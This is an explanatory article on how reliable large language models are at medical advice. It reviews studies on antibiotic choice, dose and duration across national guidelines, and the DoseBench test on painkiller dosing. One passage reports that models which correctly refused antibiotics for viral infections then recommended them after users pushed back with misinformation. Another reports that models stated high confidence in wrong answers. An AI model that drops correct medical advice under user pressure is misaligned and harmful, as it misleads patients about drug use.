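# How reliable is medical advice from large language models? Errors in drug choice, dosage and history-taking, and the use of expert knowledge to reduce them

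## What sound medical advice has to get right

A large language model is a computer program that answers questions by predicting likely words, which it learns to do by training on a very large body of text. The public mostly uses these models through chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. People ask chatbots what their symptoms might mean, which drug to take, how much of it and for how long, and some doctors and pharmacists ask them similar questions at work. When the advice is wrong, the model may lack a medical fact, misapply one it has, or not have enough information about the patient. These faults have different remedies, so choosing the right one depends on knowing which fault caused the mistake.

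OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 300 million people a week were asking ChatGPT about health in July 2026. The figure was 230 million in January, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. These are the company's own counts, but independent surveys of Americans also find that many people use AI for health information. KFF (2026), a health policy organisation, found that 29% of US adults use AI tools for this purpose at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) found that 25% have used a chatbot to work out what is causing symptoms, 22% to learn about treatments and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor.

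Models also get nearly every question right on the written examinations that medical students sit. These scores are limited evidence that a model can give sound advice, because the questions supply facts that a doctor would have to gather, such as the patient's age, test results and allergies, and usually come with a short list of answers to choose from. Someone asking a chatbot for advice has to guess which facts matter. *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (Riddle, 2026) describes a trial in which members of the public who consulted chatbots about written cases named the right condition only about a third of the time. "People don't know what they are supposed to be telling the model," the Oxford researcher Andrew Bean told Riddle after the trial.

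### The parts of a drug recommendation

A recommendation to take an antibiotic is usable only if it includes eight decisions, each of which depends on facts about the patient.

| Part | What it settles | Patient facts it depends on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whether to treat | Does this person need a drug at all? | Symptoms and their severity, pregnancy, risk of complications, the person's own wishes |
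| Drug | Which one? | Allergies, pregnancy, kidney and liver function, other medicines, earlier infections |
| Dose | How much each time? | Age, weight, kidney and liver function |
| Route | By mouth, into a vein, on the skin? | Age, how ill the person is, ability to swallow |
| Interval | How many times a day? | Kidney function, age, and which form of the drug the person has |
| Duration | For how many days? | Sex, pregnancy, other illnesses |
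| Warnings | Which side effects and dangers to watch for? | Existing conditions, other medicines, stage of pregnancy |
| Follow-up | When to check again, and what should prompt an earlier check? | Test results, pregnancy, whether symptoms improve |

An error in any one of the eight rows can do harm, even if the other seven are right. The right answer in one row can also depend on another. A slow-release tablet needs fewer doses a day than the plain version of the same drug, so a correct dose at the wrong interval can double or halve what the patient takes each day.

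### One bladder infection, several right answers

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that it burns when she urinates and that she needs to go all the time, and asks what to take. She probably has a bladder infection, which doctors call cystitis or a lower urinary tract infection. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) publishes the official guideline on how to treat it.

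If she is not pregnant and is otherwise well, she may not need an antibiotic that day. NICE asks doctors to consider either an immediate prescription or a back-up one, which she uses only if her symptoms worsen or have not begun to improve within 48 hours. The first-choice drugs are nitrofurantoin (one 100 mg slow-release capsule twice a day for three days) and, if the bacteria are unlikely to be resistant to it, trimethoprim (200 mg twice a day for three days). She should be told that nausea and diarrhoea are possible side effects, and that she needs medical help if she gets rapidly worse or is no better after 48 hours on the drug. Fever would suggest that the infection has reached her kidneys, in which case a different guideline applies.

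Pregnancy changes most of this advice. NICE recommends prescribing an antibiotic immediately and taking a urine sample for the laboratory before the first dose. The nitrofurantoin course is seven days instead of three, but the drug is unsuitable close to the due date because it may destroy red blood cells in the newborn. The alternatives are cefalexin or, only if laboratory results show that it will work, amoxicillin. Trimethoprim is not a listed option, and it carries a risk of birth defects in early pregnancy. If a test finds bacteria in the urine of a woman without symptoms, NICE advises antibiotics only if she is pregnant.

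The choice of drug also depends on how well her kidneys work. Laboratories use a blood test to estimate how fast the kidneys filter blood, a figure known as eGFR, and NICE recommends nitrofurantoin only at 45 ml a minute or more. Between 30 and 44, a doctor may use it with caution against bacteria that resist several drugs, if the likely benefit outweighs the risk. A healthy 25-year-old has probably never had a reason to learn her eGFR, but an 80-year-old's may be low enough to rule out nitrofurantoin, the first drug on the list.

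How much a penicillin allergy matters when treating a woman's cystitis depends on where she lives. In England the allergy rules out neither first-choice drug. It matters only if those drugs fail or do not suit her, because one of the second choices, pivmecillinam, is a penicillin, though this is not obvious from its name. In Copenhagen pivmecillinam is the first choice, at 400 mg three times a day for three days, and Region Hovedstaden's *Akut ukompliceret cystitis* switches allergic patients to nitrofurantoin or trimethoprim. For women with a serious additional illness such as diabetes, Region Hovedstaden's *Kompliceret cystitis* lengthens the course to five days. If such a woman is allergic to penicillin and her kidneys filter less than 45 ml a minute, the Danish page recommends no drug and refers the doctor to a microbiologist.

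Guidelines elsewhere also differ. The European Association of Urology's pocket guideline, *Urological Infections* (2024), includes a single 3 g dose of fosfomycin among its first choices, while NICE keeps the drug in reserve. It also recommends nitrofurantoin for five days, compared with three in NICE's guidance. For Norwegian nursing homes, ASP, the national antibiotic centre for primary care, recommends pivmecillinam at 200 mg three times a day, half the Copenhagen dose, for five days. *Tilrår kortare antibiotikakurar for å førebyggje resistens* (2025), a news item in the Norwegian dental journal Tidende, reports that Norway's health directorate cut the standard course for pregnant women with cystitis from seven days to five in 2025. A pregnant woman who asks the same question in Oslo and in London should therefore get different answers, so a chatbot needs her location to give the right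 one.

### How a model arrives at an answer

Developers train a model on huge quantities of text by having it predict the next word. After each prediction, they adjust billions of internal numbers, called parameters, to make the actual next word slightly more probable. Further training on sample answers and on ratings of the model's own answers makes it follow instructions and hold a conversation. The finished model produces its answers from these parameters and contains no separate set of guidelines to look things up in. Its answers will usually be right about a drug fact that thousands of pages repeat in much the same form, but they are less reliable about one that appears on few pages or changed last year.

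Answering a question does not change a model's parameters. The program computes a probability for every word fragment that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats this until the answer is complete. Many current models first write out their reasoning at length in the same way. After the words "nitrofurantoin 100 mg twice a day for", both "three days" and "seven days" are plausible continuations, and the word "pregnant" earlier in the conversation ought to shift the odds towards seven. If a pregnant woman has not mentioned her pregnancy, nothing in the text shifts them. The model may generate a question about pregnancy if its training has made that likely. Otherwise it will produce a fluent answer for a typical patient.

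A model answers from two sources, what it learned in training and the text it is given with the question. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) described weaknesses in both in *Safety challenges of AI in medicine*. Training data were typically some months old, and models made up answers they did not know and could wrongly guess what a person meant when the question lacked context. Developers have since worked on the second source. Many chatbots can search the web, and a developer can have the system fetch passages from a medical text and give them to the model, a method called retrieval. Since July 2026 American users of ChatGPT have also been able to connect their medical records, so a question about a bladder infection might reach the model with a list of medicines and recent kidney tests. Records have gaps too, and OpenAI warns users that a medicine may stay on the list after they have stopped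 taking it.

### Three sources of error and two forms

A chatbot that recommends nitrofurantoin for three days to a woman who is 39 weeks pregnant has given a bad answer. The error could have come about in three ways.

- **Missing knowledge.** The model lacks the relevant medical fact or has it wrong. Nothing it absorbed in training, and nothing in front of it, links nitrofurantoin in late pregnancy to harm in the newborn.
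- **Misapplied knowledge.** The model has the fact and applies it wrongly to this patient. Ask it directly when to avoid nitrofurantoin and it lists the last weeks of pregnancy, yet it recommends the drug to a woman who has just written that her baby is due on Thursday.
- **Missing patient information.** The woman did not mention that she was pregnant, the model did not ask, and no record supplied it. For the patient described in the conversation, the answer was reasonable.

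A model can give the same wrong answer because it lacks a medical fact or because it never learned a detail about the patient, so a researcher who only counts wrong answers cannot tell these causes apart. Distinguishing them takes a further test, such as asking the model about the fact alone or repeating the case with the missing detail included. Giving the model the relevant guideline page should help when it lacks knowledge, but it won't help a woman whose pregnancy never comes up unless the page also prompts the model to ask.

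Errors can also be of commission or omission. A chatbot makes an error of commission when it recommends something inappropriate, such as pivmecillinam for a woman with a penicillin allergy. It makes an error of omission when it leaves out something the patient needs, such as when it recommends the right drug and duration to a pregnant woman but doesn't tell her to have her urine tested first. Either kind can arise from any of the three sources. A study that counts only errors of commission will make a model that recommends very little look better than it is, because a chatbot that answers every question with "see a doctor" never names a wrong drug.

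### What counts as the right answer

Researchers decide whether an answer is wrong by comparing it with a reference standard, which may be a guideline, a drug label, a formulary (an official list of drugs with their doses, uses and warnings) or the judgement of a panel of specialists. The choice of standard can affect whether an answer counts as wrong. In the bladder infection example, the Copenhagen prescription is the wrong drug to start with, and at the wrong dose, when judged against NICE.

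Official sources can disagree even within one country. When NICE consulted on its draft guideline *Urinary tract infections (lower)*, the British Infection Association objected that the draft gave one dose of pivmecillinam, taken from the British National Formulary, while Public Health England recommended another. NICE replied in the published comments that it uses the formulary for doses and would raise the matter with the formulary.

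Some of the disagreement arises because guidelines deliberately leave room for judgement. NICE's *UTI (lower)* (2019), a summary of the guideline, explains that NICE writes "offer" when it is more certain that a treatment helps and "consider" when the evidence is less clear. For women who are not pregnant, NICE uses "consider", so one doctor may prescribe an antibiotic immediately while another gives a back-up prescription, and both have followed the guideline.

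Guidelines can also lag behind new evidence. Llor, Monfà, Garcia-Sangenís and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical and bacteriological effectiveness of three different short-course antibiotic regimens*, randomly assigned 768 Spanish women with urinary infections to one of four treatments. A week later, symptoms had gone in 74% of those on nitrofurantoin and 59% of those who had taken a single dose of fosfomycin. Pivmecillinam (70%) and two doses of fosfomycin (67%) fell in between, though these differences were less certain. The researchers want fosfomycin's place as a first choice re-evaluated. A model that recommends the single dose today follows the 2024 European guideline, but the newest trial gives reason to doubt that advice. The trial does not confirm the English regimen of nitrofurantoin twice a day for three days either, because the women took it three times a day for five days.

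Having a panel of doctors grade answers avoids dependence on any one document, but the score then reflects those doctors' opinions. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports such a test. Physicians wrote replies to representative health conversations, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI, and a separate panel compared these with replies from OpenAI's models. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant, the model then available to free users, above the physicians, and found that it less often missed warning signs, ignored local healthcare or failed to ask for information it needed. This is a strong result on the weak points described above. But OpenAI was testing its own product, and the panel judged written replies, with no record of what happened to patients who followed them.

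## Choosing an antibiotic: tests on written cases and hospital records

*GP or ChatGPT?* (Nguyen, Amin and colleagues, 2025) tested models against four national guidelines, because the correct antibiotic depends on the country. It used 24 vignettes (short written patient cases) from earlier research. The cases covered common infections in general practice, such as sore throat, sinusitis, acne and bladder infection, and gave the patient's sex, age group and other illnesses. Under the guidelines, only 12 of the 24 patients needed an antibiotic.

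Four general practitioners (GPs), one each from Ireland, the UK, the USA and Norway, wrote a treatment plan for every case, as did six models: GPT-4o (in ChatGPT), Gemini, Copilot, Mistral Large 2, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the smallest version of Llama 3.1. Doctors and models answered the same questions about the diagnosis, whether to prescribe, the drug, its dose and duration, advice for the patient and the guideline they had used. The researchers compared each doctor's answers with the guideline of that doctor's country, and each model's answers with all four guidelines. The table gives the lowest and highest score in each group.

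| | Four GPs | Models, USA | Models, UK | Models, Ireland | Models, Norway |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnosis | 96–100% | 92–100% | 92–100% | 88–100% | 96% |
| Whether to prescribe | 83–92% | 88–100% | 88–100% | 83–100% | 92–96% |
| Drug | 58–92% | 50–100% | 50–100% | 58–100% | 50–67% |
| Dose and duration | 50–75% | 0–75% | 8–92% | 0–50% | 0–17% |
| Correct guideline cited | 100% | 29–100% | 4–96% | 4–54% | 0–13% |

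The doctors were also weak on dose and duration, and the best of them matched the guideline in 75% of cases. GPT-4o equalled that score against the American guideline and chose the recommended drug every time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the British guideline on every drug and on 92% of doses and durations, which was better than any of the doctors. Llama got no doses right against the American guideline. But four doctors are too few to represent their profession, and the drug and dose scores appear to be based on only the 12 cases that needed treatment, so one case changes a score by about eight percentage points.

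After diagnosis, the models did best at deciding whether the patient needed an antibiotic. But the written cases didn't include patients who argued with that decision. *Clinical Safety of AI-Generated Antibiotic Prescribing Advice*, a preprint, describes a test of five models on 1,000 simulated viral infections, for which antibiotics are useless. In 6.6% of responses, the model recommended an antibiotic straight away. Whenever a model refused, the researchers sent a second message containing medical misinformation, and a further 17.3% of responses then recommended one. These models had just refused correctly, so a lack of knowledge about antibiotics and viruses is very unlikely to explain the later errors.

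### The Norwegian result

The six models diagnosed 96% of the cases correctly and were nearly always right about whether to prescribe, but even the best matched the Norwegian guideline's dose and duration in only 17% of cases. When asked which guideline they had used, the models almost always named one, but it was the right one in at most 13% of cases.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the models learned mostly from American text. The American scores fit this explanation, because the better models followed American guidance even though the prompts for that comparison named no country. Language may also have played a part, as all the questions were in English and the Norwegian guideline, though easy to find online, is in Norwegian. But language can't be the whole explanation, since Ireland's guideline is in English and GPT-4o cited it correctly in 8% of cases, compared with 96% for the British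 one. Ireland and Norway are small countries, and their guidelines probably make up very little of any model's training text.

These errors seem to come from missing knowledge, but the study can't confirm this because the researchers did not ask the models for the Norwegian dose on its own or repeat the cases with the guideline page supplied. A later test of questions about local hospital guidelines also suggests missing knowledge. According to EMJ's *AI Antibiotic Chatbot Shows Clinical Promise*, a model running on local computers gave fully correct answers to 11% of the questions when it could not search the guidelines. A more advanced general-purpose model reached 46% when the researchers asked it for locally relevant advice, so a better model helps but still gets more than half of the answers at least partly wrong.

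### Why the right drug differs from place to place

National guidelines differ partly because bacteria differ between countries. Health authorities base their advice on laboratory records of resistance, meaning how often the local bacteria survive a given drug. Resistance can also vary between hospitals and change within a few years. Hospital doctors often have to start treatment before the laboratory has identified the bacterium, so they choose the drug most likely to work, and their own hospital's resistance figures are the most useful guide. A model can't learn these figures if they weren't in its training text. In some places, nobody has them. *Evolution of technology and disparities in antimicrobial stewardship* (Maguire, Clary and colleagues, 2026) reports that a fifth of the countries enrolled in the World Health Organization's surveillance system cannot provide resistance data.

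A doctor who is unsure what is causing an infection can choose a broad-spectrum antibiotic, which kills many kinds of bacteria. A narrower drug may miss the cause, and a patient with a severe infection may die if the first antibiotic doesn't work. But broad-spectrum antibiotics also kill harmless gut bacteria, which can allow *Clostridioides difficile* to cause severe diarrhoea, and they favour resistant strains that may later infect other people. Giacobbe, Marelli and colleagues, in *Advantages and limitations of large language models for antibiotic prescribing*, describe the task as balancing the best treatment for the patient against the need to reduce resistance.

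Treatment length involves a similar trade-off. A course that is too long exposes the patient to side effects and the bacteria to more of the drug, while one that is too short may not cure the infection.

### Fourteen models on 60 infections

De Vito, Geremia and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing large language models for antibiotic prescribing in different clinical scenarios*, tested 14 models on 60 harder cases in September 2024. Three specialists wrote the cases, which covered ten types of infection, from pneumonia to infected heart valves. The cases included laboratory results showing which antibiotics worked against the patient's bacterium, so the models had to guess far less about local resistance. Nine infectious-disease specialists graded the 840 answers without knowing which model had written them, and senior professors settled disagreements.

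Across all the models, 48% of drug choices were correct, 25% were overtreatment, 18% were partly correct and 9% were wrong. OpenAI's o1 did best, with 71.7% correct and one wrong answer, while Gemini did worst, with 31.7% correct and 23.3% wrong.

The kind of error depended on the infection. For pneumonia, 60.7% of the answers were overtreatment. For bacteria that resist most drugs, only 3.4% were, presumably because few stronger drugs remain, but the share of wrong answers was twice that in the test overall.

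The models were correct more often on dose than on drug choice, with dose accuracy ranging from 60.0% for Gemini to 96.7% for o1. The specialists evidently graded the dose for whichever drug the model had named, since o1 had more correct doses than correct drugs. Gemini had the best score for duration, 75.0%, although it had the worst scores for drug choice and dose. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recommended too long a course in 41.7% of cases.

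Each part of a prescription has its own score, so the results don't show how often a whole prescription was right. For o1, which got 70.0% of durations right, the share of fully correct prescriptions must be between 38% and 70%, depending on how often its errors occurred in the same cases.

Models did well on dose in this study but poorly in the four-country study, and the different reference standards probably explain much of the difference. Nguyen and colleagues gave credit only when dose and duration both matched one national guideline. The specialists judging the 14 models used the best recent evidence, with the Americans mainly following American guidelines and the Europeans European ones. A model that gave the usual dose instead of the Norwegian dose would therefore do well in this study and badly in the four-country study.

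Two reviews misquote the 14-model figures. *Large Language Models in Infectious Diseases* (Gorenshtein, Klang and colleagues, 2026) gives a range of 0–92% for dose and duration, but that is the range in the four-country study. Maguire and colleagues report that 27–97% of doses were correct, but 27% is the share of Gemini's doses that were too low.

An earlier experiment suggests that models can state medical knowledge more reliably than they apply it. De Vito, Geremia and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing ChatGPT’s theoretical knowledge and prescriptive accuracy in bacterial infections*, gave the same questions to GPT-4, four trainee doctors and four specialists. On open questions about theory, a panel rated 67% of GPT-4's answers fully or almost fully correct, compared with 26% of the specialists' answers. But on cases with laboratory results, GPT-4 identified how the bacterium was resisting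 treatment in 8% of cases, compared with 27% for the specialists. There were only 24 cases, so this difference could be due to chance.

GPT-4 also favoured colistin, an older and less recommended drug, over newer ones, and it tended to recommend courses that were too long. The researchers suspect that its training data contained more about old drugs and long courses. If so, these two errors do come from its knowledge.

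### Blood cultures at a veterans' hospital

Most of this research uses written cases. Gorenshtein and colleagues reviewed 31 studies and found real clinical data in only 10. One exception is *Evaluating chain-of-thought prompting in a GPT chatbot for BCID2 interpretation and stewardship* (Tassone, Hitchcock and colleagues, 2025), which followed 43 patients with bacteria in their blood at a veterans' hospital in Richmond, Virginia. When a blood sample grows bacteria, a rapid test called BCID2 identifies the species and some resistance genes in about an hour. The hospital's antimicrobial stewardship team then advises on treatment, to see that patients get an effective antibiotic that is no broader than necessary.

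The researchers built a chatbot on GPT-4, uploaded local and national guidelines to it and instructed it to reason step by step. A member of the team entered the test result and a few anonymised facts about the patient. Infectious-disease doctors who had not treated the patients then compared the chatbot's and the team's advice with their own reading of the full record. Two doctors assessed nearly every case, for a total of 84 evaluations.

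The evaluators rated the chatbot's advice harmful or inadequate in 11 evaluations (13%) and the team's in three (4%). Two of the team's three were for a note that named the wrong species but gave the right treatment. The chatbot's 11 were all about treatment and involved eight patients. The difference only just reached statistical significance, and the evaluators knew which advice came from the chatbot, which may have influenced them. The gap was wider for antibiotic advice, which they judged the best available in 94% of the team's recommendations and 63% of the chatbot's. The chatbot chose too broad a drug in 15 of the 43 cases.

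Some of the chatbot's errors look like misapplied knowledge, such as failing to cover every bacterium in a mixed infection or adjusting a dose wrongly for weak kidneys. Missing knowledge is unlikely to be the main cause, because the chatbot had the guidelines and never misread the rapid test. It also rarely advised stopping treatment when skin bacteria had contaminated a blood sample, although the patient then needs no antibiotic. This may be because the researchers had not told it how many of the samples grew bacteria, which is one of the signs doctors use to recognise contamination.

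Models had struggled before to fit the treatment to the patient. *Can we rely on artificial intelligence to guide antimicrobial therapy?* (AlGain, Marra and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which 11% to 44% of treatment answers were wrong, depending on patient factors such as pregnancy, drug allergy or kidney disease. The error rate was highest for children.

### GPT-5.2 and the doctors of a Bucharest hospital

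A newer model did better than hospital doctors on a narrower question. *Large Language Model Recommendations for Empiric Antibiotics Versus Clinician Prescribing* (Antonie, Ionescu and colleagues, 2026) examined 493 admissions to an emergency hospital in Bucharest between 2020 and 2024, all of patients who had received antibiotics for a suspected infection on their first day. In February 2026 the researchers gave GPT-5.2 a summary of each patient's record from those first 24 hours, along with figures on which bacteria the hospital had been seeing and which drugs worked against them. They then compared the antibiotics the model recommended for that day with those the doctors had prescribed.

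They judged both by rules about three groups of drugs that hospitals try to use sparingly: carbapenems, which are among the strongest antibiotics; drugs against *Pseudomonas*, a bacterium that often resists treatment; and drugs against MRSA, a resistant form of *Staphylococcus aureus*. In outline, a regimen broke the rules if it included one of these drugs without a justification in the record. Septic shock, intensive care or a raised risk of resistant bacteria, for instance after a recent hospital stay, could justify a broad drug. For MRSA drugs, the researchers looked for a record that the patient had carried MRSA before.

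The doctors' prescriptions broke the rules in 17.0% of admissions and the model's in 4.9%. The model also used the three groups less often overall, in 39.6% of admissions compared with 58.6% for the doctors.

These rules count only one error of commission, choosing a drug that is too broad, so a model that recommended a narrow antibiotic to everyone would never break them. The study provides a partial check on this in 158 patients for whom the laboratory had grown a bacterium and tested which drugs worked against it. By the researchers' counts, the model's choice would have worked in 110 of these patients (70%) and the doctors' choice in 97 (61%), even though the model recommended fewer broad drugs. For ten patients, the doctor's drug would have worked and the model's would not.

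The comparison favoured the model in some ways. The record of the first 24 hours may include signs of severe illness that appeared after the doctor had prescribed, and the resistance figures covered the whole year, including the months after the admission. A doctor may also have noticed a patient getting worse but not recorded it, and the rules treated anything unrecorded as absent. In 70% of admissions the model and the doctor chose no drug in common, so nobody knows how those patients would have fared on the model's choice. The researchers claim only that the model followed their rules more closely than the doctors did. They did not judge whether the length of treatment was right.

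### What newer tests add

Most of the models in these studies are old. The four-country, 14-model and blood-culture studies used models from 2024 or earlier. (The four-country paper dates its tests to August 2025, five months after it was published, which is presumably a misprint for 2024.) Of the 14 models, o1 is most like a current chatbot, because it was among the first to write out its reasoning before answering. GPT-5.2 is much more recent, though OpenAI has released newer models since.

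The Bucharest study doesn't show how much the local resistance figures helped, because GPT-5.2 had them for every patient. *Knowledge and Reasoning Augmented Learning for Language Model Assisted Antimicrobial Decision Support* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's answers with and without local guidelines. Its current version tests Qwen3.8-27B, a 2026 model small enough for a hospital to run itself, on 123 antibiotic cases from Peking Union Medical College Hospital. Another model graded the answers from 0 to 1. Qwen averaged 0.748 alone and 0.819 when it also received passages from the hospital's guidelines.

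With the same passages, the score fell from 0.509 to 0.467 on 100 published cases from JAMA, an American medical journal. It also fell in versions of the model that the researchers had trained further. They suggest this is because the Beijing guidelines differ from those behind the JAMA answers. The JAMA cases also ranged well beyond antibiotics, so many of the retrieved passages may have been irrelevant. The drop is small and the researchers did not test whether it could be due to chance, but it gives some reason to doubt that one hospital's guidelines will improve a model's advice everywhere.

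Dose may be less of a problem when a model has both a guideline and the patient's laboratory results. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Based Clinical Decision Support for Antibiotic Selection and Dose Recommendation*, studied 331 pneumonia patients in two Chinese hospitals. Their best system gave DeepSeek-V3, another older model, guideline passages, similar past cases, rules written by doctors and the patient's liver and kidney test results. They compared its recommendations with prescriptions that two lung specialists had reviewed, using a score that counts both missed and unnecessary drugs and equals 1 for a perfect match.

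At the hospital where it was developed, the system scored 0.81 for the choice of drugs and 0.75 when the dose, frequency and route also had to match. At the second hospital, the scores were 0.86 and 0.85. Prescriptions there may have been easier to predict, since quinolones, a family of antibiotics, made up 72% of them, compared with 53% in the test group at the first hospital.

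## Whether to take another painkiller: the DoseBench test

People who buy painkillers without a prescription have to work out each dose themselves, and some ask a chatbot whether they can take more. The two most common are ibuprofen and acetaminophen, which is called paracetamol in Britain and sold in the US as Tylenol. The dosing rules are on the packet and many web pages, so a model is far more likely to know them than Norway's antibiotic doses. Applying the rules to what the person has already taken is harder.

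In *Can I Take Another Dose?*, Kousar, Han and colleagues (2026) present DoseBench, a test of models' advice on whether to take another painkiller. The first version, from June 2026, put 81 questions to four models. An October revision expanded the test to 230 questions and eight models. The questions imitate the way consumers write, and some come from Reddit.

Annotators worked out the correct answer to each question from American drug labels and gave it one of three labels:

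- **Yes** if the dose met every rule on any reasonable reading of the question.
- **No** if it broke a rule on any reasonable reading, even if other details were missing.
- **Ambiguous** if a missing fact could change the answer.

The models had to choose one of the same three answers, explain the choice briefly and rate their confidence from 1 to 10. The researchers asked each model every question five times and scored its most common answer.

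### Three limits on the next dose

A label permits another dose only if the amount taken at once is within the single-dose limit, enough time has passed since the last dose, and the new dose plus everything taken in the previous 24 hours does not exceed the daily maximum. The 24 hours are counted back from the new dose, so the total does not reset at midnight. In DoseBench, a dose taken exactly 24 hours ago no longer counts towards the total.

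Dose limits for acetaminophen (paracetamol) depend on the product and the country. The maker of Tylenol Extra Strength, which contains 500 mg per caplet, tells Americans to take two caplets (1,000 mg) every six hours and no more than six (3,000 mg) in 24 hours. In Britain, the NHS's *Paracetamol for adults* allows the same dose again after four hours, and up to eight 500 mg tablets (4,000 mg) in 24 hours.

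One of the real questions was whether it is safe to take 2,000 mg of paracetamol at once, twice a day. The answer is no, because each dose is double the single-dose limit. Doses 12 hours apart do easily meet the interval rule, and the total of 4,000 mg is just within the British daily maximum. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, answered yes with a confidence of 9 out of 10, because the total was within the daily limit.

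GPT-4o-mini correctly answered the question "Can i take 1500mg of paracetamol at once?" It advised against it because adults should usually take no more than 1,000 mg at once. The model could therefore produce the single-dose limit it needed for the 2,000 mg question, but there it checked only the daily total. This looks like misapplied knowledge, though one pair of answers isn't enough to tell how many of its other errors had the same cause.

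The 24-hour limit can also decide the answer. Suppose a woman in Chicago takes two Extra Strength caplets at 8 a.m., 2 p.m. and 8 p.m., then wakes in pain at 3 a.m. and wants two more. The dose is the right size, and seven hours have passed since the last one. But she has taken 3,000 mg since 8 a.m. the previous day, and another 1,000 mg would bring the total to 4,000 mg, over the American limit. She has to wait until 8 a.m., when the first dose no longer counts towards the 24-hour total and two more caplets would bring it to 3,000 mg. A model that started counting at midnight would leave out all three earlier doses and answer that she could take two more now.

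If she lived in London and had taken the same amounts at the same times, the 3 a.m. dose would bring her to exactly 4,000 mg, which the NHS allows. A cold remedy containing paracetamol would change the answer in either city, because it counts towards the total. Ibuprofen would not count, because it is a different drug with its own limits.

### Which mistakes the models made

Accuracy counts all errors equally, but telling someone to take a forbidden dose is usually worse than telling them to wait unnecessarily. Kousar and colleagues therefore also report a false approval rate, the share of the 114 questions labelled "no" that a model answered with "yes". The table gives both measures, and its last column shows each model's total wrong answers minus its false approvals.

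| Model | Accuracy | False approval rate | Forbidden doses approved, of 114 | Other errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 62.2% | 22.8% | 26 | 61 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 57.8% | 24.6% | 28 | 69 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 54.8% | 14.9% | 17 | 87 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 54.3% | 48.2% | 55 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.0% | 28.9% | 33 | 75 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 53.0% | 14.0% | 16 | 92 |
| Llama-3-8B | 49.6% | 36.0% | 41 | 75 |
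| Mistral-7B | 44.8% | 60.5% | 69 | 58 |

GPT-5.6-terra and GPT-4o-mini differ by a single correct answer, but GPT-4o-mini approved more than three times as many forbidden doses, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Someone comparing only their accuracy would see no reason to prefer either model.

None of these accuracy scores is good. A program that always answered "no" would be right on 114 of the 230 questions, or 49.6%. It would never approve a forbidden dose, but it would also refuse every safe one. Llama-3-8B got the same number right as this program would, and Mistral-7B got fewer. GPT-5.6-terra got only 12 more.

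Larger models were not consistently safer. Qwen2.5-14B has about twice as many parameters as Qwen2.5-7B and approved half as many forbidden doses, with the same accuracy. The larger Qwen2.5-32B was more accurate than either but approved more forbidden doses than the 14B model, although that difference could be due to chance.

### Why GPT-5.6-terra scored only 54.8%

GPT-5.6-terra, the newest model in the test, made 104 errors, of which only 17 were false approvals. In the other 87, it must have called a forbidden dose ambiguous, failed to approve a permitted dose, or given a firm answer when information was missing. If it correctly refused all 97 of the forbidden doses that it did not approve, it got only 29 of the remaining 116 questions right. If it got more than 29 of those right, it must have called some of the forbidden doses ambiguous.

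Some of these errors matter more than others. A person who hears that a forbidden dose is "ambiguous" has not been told to take it, and one who waits unnecessarily stays in pain for longer. But a "yes" to an ambiguous question can be dangerous, and the false approval rate doesn't include it. One question came from someone who had taken Tylenol several times that day, had forgotten how many times, and wanted two more before bed. In the June version, a model answered "yes" in all five attempts. Its explanations made this conditional on the earlier doses having been small or within the limit, which the person didn't know.

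The settings may also have lowered GPT-5.6-terra's score. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes Terra as a "capable lower-cost option" below the flagship, Sol. On HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's own test of help for clinicians, Terra scored 57.7, ahead of the earlier GPT-5.5 (51.8) and not far behind Sol (60.5). *Introducing GPT-5.6 series*, a page on OpenAI's developer forum, lists six settings for how much the model reasons before answering, from "none" to "max". DoseBench used "none" for both GPT-5.6-terra and GPT-5.4-mini. Extra reasoning ought to help with a question that requires checking three limits and adding up doses across midnight, so these scores probably understate what the two models can do.

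### Asking again, and trusting a confident answer

Asking the same question twice to see whether the answer changes is weak protection against a wrong answer. In the June version, GPT-4o-mini's repeated answers agreed 84.9% of the time, but its most frequent answer was right on only 55.6% of the questions. All four models in that version were much more consistent than accurate.

The models' stated confidence was little more useful. In the October version, GPT-5.6-terra's confidence averaged 9.2 out of 10 when it was right and 8.6 when it was wrong. For GPT-4o-mini, the averages were 8.8 and 8.6. A reader couldn't tell from a score of 9 whether a particular answer was right.

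The June results also give some idea of how well models noticed missing facts. On questions designed around missing information, GPT-4o-mini was right 33% of the time, while Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B were right 83% of the time. Llama's 83% is less impressive because it got only 13% right on questions that depended on the interval between doses. A model can do well on the missing-information questions simply by choosing "ambiguous" often, and the researchers found models choosing it when the facts supported a firm "no". The 81 questions were divided among five types, so each percentage is based on few cases.

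### Adding a checklist or the drug facts

Kousar and colleagues tried two kinds of guidance. They reminded the models what to check, which should help if the errors came from skipped checks. They also supplied the limits, in case the models had those wrong. Each kind of guidance had a drawback.

The checklist prompted models to check the dose, the timing and whether any information was missing, which made them more cautious. Caution helps when the right answer is "no" or "ambiguous", but it also tends to make models withhold doses that the label permits. A more cautious model is therefore not necessarily better at telling a permitted dose from a forbidden one.

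Supplying the drug facts raised accuracy, which suggests that missing knowledge caused some of the errors. A model may know that adults can take up to 4,000 mg of acetaminophen a day but not that the limit for a particular American product is 3,000 mg. Yet the facts could also make models overlook missing information, probably because a list of limits prompts them to calculate. Given a maximum dose, an interval and a daily total, a model can apply these limits to the numbers in the question and get an answer, even if the person mentioned only the latest of several doses. Retrieval could have the same side effect, since it also gives the model facts to apply.

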